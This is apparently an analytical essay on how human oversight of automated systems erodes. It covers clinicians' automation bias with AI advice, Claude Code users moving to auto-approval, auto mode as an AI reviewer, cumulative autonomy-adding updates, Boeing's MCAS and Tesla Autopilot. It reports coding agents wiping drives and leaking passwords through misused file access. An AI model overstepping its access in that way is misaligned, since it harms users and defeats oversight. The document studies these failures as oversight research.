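In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on mammography that reviewers still cite as one of the clearest. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to give the supposed product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives the results:

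| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a detection rate, the *d* in the formula for harm. Even the very experienced readers caught fewer than half of the errors. The experiment provides little evidence about the exemption itself, because mammography software is a device under the first criterion. But a radiologist who uses a regulated product is also supposed to form her own view of the image.

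Language models are closer to the kind of software the exemption is about, because they can work from a written case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

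The effect on the three cases with flawed advice must have been larger than the overall gap of 14 points, because the other half of the first group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so they were not facing the kind of emergency that FDA's rule on urgent software is meant to exclude.

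The trial had no group that worked without AI. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so some of the gap may reflect the help that the others did not get on three of their cases. The trial shows that physicians failed to make up for the errors, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. All 72 physicians had AI training. Some of them also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of how accurate the advice was likely to be. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. So doctors can check advice better if they are warned when it may be wrong. The warnings came from three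 other language models, though, so part of the checking was automated.

### When the sources seem to agree

The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came close to testing this directly. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer.

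CORA helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
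| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians were doing roughly what the law intends, and this was usually sensible. CORA was right 93 percent of the time on questions where a majority of raters found a supporting citation, compared with 66 percent where they found none. Chanda and colleagues therefore describe the reliance as discriminating, unlike the indiscriminate deference usually meant by automation bias. But when a source appeared to support a wrong answer, the physicians gave up a right one in 15 of 23 cases. They had reviewed the basis for the recommendation, which was on the screen, and the review misled them.

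The lower row of the table contains only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The study also did not randomly assign convincing citations to answers, so wrong answers with plausible sources may have belonged to harder questions. The physicians had to rate the sources, but in a clinic nobody makes them open a citation, and those who don't open it cannot notice that it fails to support the answer. The study could not measure how many would open it by choice.

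The software's explanations of its own output have also been a weak protection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians given biased AI advice did not do significantly better when it came with an explanation. An accompanying editorial warned that time pressure in ordinary practice would probably make such errors worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more as the advice becomes harder to verify, and that explanations occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

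A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, provides contrary evidence. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the tool was wrong and gave an explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21 percent while the physicians' accuracy held steady, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

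But the physicians became more deferential if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This may be the most practical of these findings, since a busy doctor has an obvious reason to look at the answer first. FDA's recommendations on the fourth criterion cover what the clinician can see but not when she sees it.

### Whether the skill itself fades

A doctor can check the software only if they can still do the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of this ability at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. The AI was automatically on for some dates and off for others. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than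 2,000 procedures each.

Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A larger share of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to automated support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

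But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been working faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Even with the AI on, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3 percent, below the rate before anyone had used it. Busier lists or different patients could explain both declines, but so could a loss of attention that the AI only partly made up for, and the study can't separate these explanations. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

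A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
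|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Any harm might therefore be temporary, more a change in how doctors pay attention than a loss of skill. Stopping AI may also have made little difference to the experienced Norwegians, since their detection rate had not improved with it and they may never have relied on it much. The trial included six of them, so it could have missed a modest decline.

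The Polish conditions are more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would still be relying on the tool when it missed something. But neither study counted the polyps that the AI missed and the doctor found, which would be needed to calculate how often doctors catch what the AI misses.

### From the experiment to the ward

Researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong in 30 percent of the 40 test cases, and in the two ChatGPT trials, half of the cases in the flawed condition had planted errors. Few hospitals would keep a product with error rates that high. CORA made errors without researchers planting them, and it was wrong about one time in eight on the questions that three physicians rated, which is still a high rate for a clinical tool.

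An experiment that inflates the error rate of the advice exaggerates the total harm. If the very experienced radiologists catch 45.5 percent of errors, advice that is wrong 30 percent of the time leads to about 160 wrong grades in 1,000 mammograms. Advice that is wrong 1 percent of the time leads to about 5, if they catch the same share. The real share could be lower, since people who rarely meet errors tend to stop looking for them. It could also be higher, because doctors on a ward can examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test, and they know that a mistake will hurt someone. The share of errors that doctors miss in an experiment is therefore a better guide to practice than the number of mistakes they make, but it is still an uncertain one.

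Doctors also turn down good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were wrong at first did not adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 of 171 cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an older trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), is consistent with this. It randomly gave some of its 50 physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. Those physicians scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher on the same cases than the physicians without access.

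Doctors who reject a lot of advice are not necessarily checking it well, because some of the advice they reject will be right.

Most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases and structured tasks rather than live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics. Researchers were concerned that doctors might copy the chatbot's assessments, so they tested whether a classifier could tell which notes came from doctors who had its help. The classifier did little better than chance, and doctors with and without the chatbot did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

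The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. The finding is reassuring, and it comes from real patients, but the notes would also be similar if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. A doctor who checked every suggestion would then write the same notes as one who checked none, except in cases where the chatbot was wrong, and the comparison did not look at those cases separately.

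## How users of AI agents stop approving each action

Many AI agents have to ask permission before they act, and the software can log each answer. This leaves a better record of how carefully users check an agent's actions than exists for doctors who follow a recommendation. The fullest records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users approve nearly every request, and many have set it to stop asking.

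### From single approvals to standing permissions

An approval prompt interrupts the agent in the middle of a task. The screen shows an action that the agent wants to take, such as running a command or changing a file, and the user accepts or refuses. A standing permission covers future actions as well. The user picks an option like "Yes, and don't ask again", and from then on the agent can repeat that kind of action freely. Under auto-approval, actions go ahead without the user's consent to each one. Claude Code groups these choices into modes, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the main ones:

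| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user decides on most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands, including deletion, go ahead inside the working folder |
| Auto | A second AI model reviews actions in the user's place |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything goes ahead without review |

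A user can get from the first row to the last without deciding to give up supervision. Suppose a developer starts in Manual mode and reads every prompt. On the second day the agent asks for the tenth time to run the project's tests, and she tells it not to ask again. Then she does the same for Python, a programming language the agent uses constantly. This permission is much broader than it looks, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. A week later she wants a long job to finish while she is at lunch, so she turns the prompts off, and it works well enough that she does it again the next day. Each step saves her time on actions she would have approved anyway.

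Users can take some of these steps from the prompts. In Manual mode, a request to run a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When the agent presents a plan for a task, the user can approve it and have the work start in auto mode.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a standing rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had a rule for a whole programming language, which permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off permission checks.

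*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, finds that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen" what the user trusts the agent to do. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which can be a poor guide to what the command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

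Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, such as by wiping a drive or leaking passwords. They judged that how users reviewed the agent's actions was part of the cause in 105 of them. Eighty of these involved users who had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough, with some overlap. People rarely report sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so these counts can't measure how risky auto-approval is. But the 31 cases suggest that some users would have missed the problem even if they had read the prompt.

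### More freedom and more interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic also looked at how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. They also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. (A turn is the stretch of work from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

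The longest uninterrupted turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Only one turn in a thousand lasted that long. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which does not require approving every action. If so, the effective level of autonomy has risen less than one would infer from the auto-approval figures.

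The way people divide work with the agent makes this plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and used a model to classify decisions by who made them. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. One instruction led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. Users who leave execution to the agent have good reason to concentrate on the plan and the result.

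The interruption figures are weaker support. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interrupting, and The Decoder, reporting the same data, wrote in a heading that they "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic had Claude, the model behind the agent, sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have had that effect.

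Anthropic also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. New users started in Manual mode by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who reach 750 sessions may also be enthusiasts who were more permissive than average from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so perhaps they intervened less because they had less to correct.

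### What developers say about their own habits

In a later study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, which fits Anthropic's account. But 40.2 percent said they let it run with little active monitoring, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default.

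One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that tools should not treat it as a preference. A product that uses past approvals to decide which questions to stop asking may be relying on the answers that users thought about least.

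Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, came closer to testing Anthropic's reading. If developers replace approval with another kind of supervision, those who give their agents more autonomy should compensate, for example by reviewing the remaining requests more closely or using more safeguards. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found no sign of this. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of development work with approval habits for seven types of agent action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. More autonomy was not significantly associated with the use of any safeguard.

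Overall, 64 percent of the developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61 percent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43 percent among those who knew of none. This may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

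These findings don't refute Anthropic's reading. In the same survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later studies, that developers may have shifted their attention from approving to watching. Both surveys also rely on self-reports. And approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible.

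In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching works well for mistakes that develop over several minutes. But a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react, so interruption can't fully replace prior approval for actions like that.

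### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent it had given in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). An approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of all requests.

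Anthropic therefore compared the prompts with plans, which the agent proposes before it starts a task. Users rejected 39 percent of plans, so they do read and object in some circumstances. But a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting one often only means asking for changes (the option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning"). The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show how many bad commands were among the 97 percent.

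To find out, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many people refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures for the overlap give the full breakdown:

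| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In the formula for harm, the testers' detection rate *d* would be 0.136. They would also have added little protection as a second check after auto mode, since they refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, about 5 percent.

The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Perhaps the testers who got through 50 prompts were hastier to begin with, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Still, the decline matches what developers say about themselves. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's own documentation: "After the tenth approval you're clicking through rather than reviewing."

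The experiment is less informative about people working on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer whose company's database is at stake would presumably check more carefully. The planted commands were also all clearly dangerous. Real mistakes often depend on context, such as a deletion that is fine in one folder and disastrous in another, and people may catch even fewer of those. Anthropic also reports only how many dangerous commands were caught in this test, not how many safe ones were flagged, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

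People did much better in an experiment with simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60 percent of the overreach. An automated reviewer blocked about 54 percent.

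A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules and blocked only about 40 percent of overreaching actions. They had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule, and then approved the actions when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

These participants saw at most 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as spending money or deleting something, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A developer reviewing her fiftieth shell command of the day has a harder task and much less reason to expect trouble. The 13.6 percent figure therefore seems to depend more on the test conditions than on any fixed limit on human attention, and clearer or rarer prompts might well raise it.

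Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, including only accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic counted serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model identified such harm in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

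Neither figure applies to ordinary sessions, because a flagged session is much more likely to contain something harmful. The flagging may also work differently in the two modes. If a blocked attempt is enough to raise a flag, auto mode would have more flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, making its percentage look better than it should. Auto mode was also still optional in those months, so its users may have been different developers with different tasks. The gap held at every level of severity and is in the same direction as the tester experiment's result, but it does not prove that auto mode prevented the harm.

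### The change of default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers at first had to switch auto mode on themselves. On 14 August 2026, it became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It remained optional a little longer for Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. timwei says the change reached every plan on 25 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the change for their organisations.

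Users can return to Manual mode with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators can set the mode for a whole organisation. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The change mostly affected people who had never chosen a default mode. They went from approving actions themselves to auto mode, with a single notice. People who had already chosen a default kept it, although Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt offering to switch. A developer who had made bypass mode her default, for example, could carry on without any checks.

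### Repair or ratification

Anthropic defends the new default as a replacement for a check that had stopped working. Users were approving almost everything, many had standing permissions that covered nearly any command, and a quarter of sessions started with no checks at all. Auto mode is stricter than what some of these users had, because it suspends the broadest standing permissions while it is on. Anthropic reports that Gusto, one of its business customers, adopted it because permission fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more work done. This doesn't justify dismissing its data, but outside replication of the tester experiment would be valuable.

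The other view is that Anthropic made official the level of autonomy users had drifted into. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) says he had moved all of his own work to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting responsibility for any mistakes. He argues that a default is different because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Some of those people may have been reading their approval prompts. An approval rate of 97 percent is an average, and it could include a careful minority who now have to find the setting that lets them keep reading them.

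Auto mode may also weaken oversight by making Claude Code less likely to stop and ask for clarification. In a February study, Anthropic called these stops an important form of oversight and found that they happened more often than people interrupted the agent. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", unless the user's instructions rely on them. Users then have fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood, and misunderstanding is the most common reason developers give for stepping in.

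Both views are right that users had largely stopped checking and that Anthropic responded by no longer expecting them to check each action. Whether this still counts as autonomy drift depends on the new assessment. Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default, partly through outside firms, so in its own safety argument the assured level of autonomy rose towards the effective level. That seems better than keeping a nominal safeguard that few people applied. But the tests mostly measured how well the automated check stops bad actions. They did not measure whether users keep watching once the prompts are gone, and Anthropic's February argument depends on users doing so. Anthropic could get useful evidence by comparing how often users interrupted the agent before and after 14 August.

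Anthropic's assessment also does not establish whether any safety arguments its customers made themselves still hold. Suppose a company approved Claude Code in July on the understanding that its developers would confirm each command. Unless someone had set the mode, an ordinary software update would have ended that arrangement by October.

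## How software updates add autonomy after approval

The new default in Claude Code moved the checking of individual actions from users to software in a single release, and Anthropic announced it. Updates that each look minor can have a similar effect over several years. A developer compares each new version with the previous one, finds little difference and releases the update. The previous version is a natural reference point because customers are using it and the developer has data on how it performs. But nobody sees the total change unless someone also compares the new version with the one originally assessed.

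### Ten small steps

Suppose a company requires a new safety review for any update that cuts human input, such as the number of times an hour a person has to confirm something, by more than 10 percent. If the company then releases ten updates that each cut the remaining input by 7 percent, none of them needs a review, but together they leave only 48 percent of the original input (0.93 to the tenth power).

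| Updates so far | Human input left | Cut since the last version | Cut since the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 86% | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 70% | 7% | 30% |
| 10 | 48% | 7% | 52% |

If the company applied the same 10 percent limit to the total change since approval, the second update would need a review. A stricter limit on each update would only slow the loss of input. With a 5 percent limit, fourteen updates of 4.9 percent each would still remove half of the input.

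The effect depends on which half of the confirmations was removed. If those confirmations were mostly routine, people may catch nearly as many errors as before. If the detection rate fell in proportion, from 0.9 to about 0.44, people would miss 56 percent of the errors instead of 10 percent, and the system would have to make fewer than a fifth as many errors to keep the number of missed errors from rising.

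The example is also simpler than real cases because it measures every update in the same unit. One real update might drop a confirmation, another might delay a warning, and a third might let the system run on new kinds of road. Nobody can multiply these changes together, so someone has to judge their combined effect, and changes that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

### How MCAS gained authority

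The best-documented case of this comes from aviation, and it shows how a safety assessment made for one version of a system can carry over to a more powerful one. It differs from a software update after approval in two ways. The change happened during development, a year before the aircraft was certified, and it concerned a flight-control function's authority, meaning how far the function could move a control surface, rather than its autonomy.

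Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft, with larger engines mounted further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the control column no longer resisted the pilot's pull as smoothly as regulations require. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original MCAS activated only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

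Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version of MCAS on 30 March 2016 that could act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. KNKT's *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019), the Indonesian accident investigators' report on the first of two fatal crashes, confirms both figures. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two activations at the new limit would use up all of its travel if the pilots did not correct them, compared with seven at the old limit.

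Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and then use the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back. The three-second assumption followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment after raising the limit on stabiliser movement, but KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests had covered only a movement of 0.6 degrees. Boeing did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser system. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because the pilots would trim out each of them.

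Several other decisions made the aircraft more dependent on the pilots' response. Boeing had a reason for each:

| Decision | Boeing's reason | Effect if the sensor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let MCAS act at low speed and in ordinary 1g flight | Handling near a stall was unacceptable | MCAS could activate soon after take-off |
| Raise the limit to 2.5 degrees | Low-speed handling needed more stabiliser movement | Each activation pushed the nose down much further |
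| Use one angle-of-attack sensor at a time | The "major" classification did not require two | A single faulty sensor could set MCAS off |
| Disable the cutout that stops nose-down trim when a pilot pulls back | MCAS could not otherwise work while a pilot was pulling | Pulling back no longer stopped the stabiliser |
| Leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | It worked in the background and needed no new procedure | Pilots did not know what was moving the stabiliser |

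On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed after 13 minutes, killing 189 people. The captain had pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing assumed. But the stabiliser kept moving for ten seconds before he used the electric trim, and after the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations, and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar sequence, killing all 157 people on board.

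Boeing's decision to give MCAS more authority in 2016 made more depend on its assumption that pilots would respond quickly to an unintended activation. Boeing already had some evidence against that assumption. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about this.

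### Who knew about the change

Boeing maintains that it did not hide MCAS. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and FAA pilots observed the new version in flight tests. But a report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, says that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change, and that key certification engineers said they were unaware of it. A later report from the same office says that Boeing's briefings mentioned the change but minimised its significance, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

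These accounts are largely compatible. Some people at the FAA knew that MCAS had been expanded, but those who could have reopened the safety assessment often did not. About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the new version, the company's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA asking to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the change, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot had heard about it.

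Boeing also had an incentive to make MCAS look like a small change. In 2013, a group of its employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function of the 737. One of them wrote that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The description was technically accurate, since MCAS is part of the speed trim system. But when a review is based on how much a product differs from its predecessor, the developer benefits from describing the difference as small.

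The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under its Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer build on the approval of an earlier model. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined this process. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It also found that the rule worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the way systems interact, or human factors.

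The rule covers whatever the manufacturer has changed and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. But with MCAS, a false sensor reading could now move the stabiliser. The panel recommended that reviews also cover the parts of an aircraft that affect what was changed.

MCAS is in some respects an imperfect example of gradual growth. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was more than fourfold, and any sensible limit on a single step should have caught it. The change also gave the software more power without reducing what pilots had to do in normal flight. It resembles the ten updates in that Boeing kept relying on an earlier safety judgement after several changes had weakened the grounds for it.

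According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the reassessment came after the crashes, in a Boeing integrated safety assessment dated 25 August 2020 that an advisory board accepted. In its own review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) treated the authority of MCAS as a safety issue separate from the use of a single sensor.

### What Tesla's cars do and what they ask of the driver

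Tesla changes its cars after customers have bought them. Since 2015 it has sent out a long series of updates, and some of the main ones affected the driver's work as follows:

| Date | What the car newly did | What changed for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Kept its lane on highways (Autosteer) | Supervised the steering instead of doing it |
| October 2018 | Suggested lane changes and took highway exits (Navigate on Autopilot) | Had to confirm each lane change |
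| April 2019 | Nothing new | Could turn the confirmations off |
| April 2020 | Stopped at traffic lights and stop signs | Had to confirm before the car went through a green light |
| October 2020 | Made turns and drove on city streets, for a small group of customers (FSD Beta) | Supervised in city traffic without confirming each manoeuvre |
| November 2022 | Nothing new | No longer needed a good driving score to get FSD Beta in North America |
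| Mid-2024 | Nothing new in this respect | Got fewer prompts to touch the wheel while the cabin camera could see that they were watching the road |

Throughout this time, customers' cars remained at Level 2. Tesla tests each new version on a limited number of cars before releasing it widely. But evidence that drivers can supervise a car that keeps its lane on a highway does little to show that they can supervise one that turns left across traffic. Arguing that they can do so safely requires new evidence, even if every version was better than the one before.

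The changes in the middle column and those in the right-hand column need different kinds of evidence. A new manoeuvre changes the errors the car can make, and many of these show up in test drives. When Tesla drops a confirmation or a prompt, the car may drive as before, so Tesla has to study the drivers instead. The November 2022 change let in drivers whom Tesla had previously excluded because of how they drove, without changing the manoeuvres or the prompts, so results from the earlier group may not apply to them.

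The two kinds of change also interact. When Tesla let drivers turn off lane-change confirmations in April 2019, those who did lost a regular reason to look in the mirror. Tesla could argue in defense that the car chose its lane changes well, but if the confirmations had been keeping some drivers attentive, those drivers would also become slower to notice errors unrelated to changing lanes.

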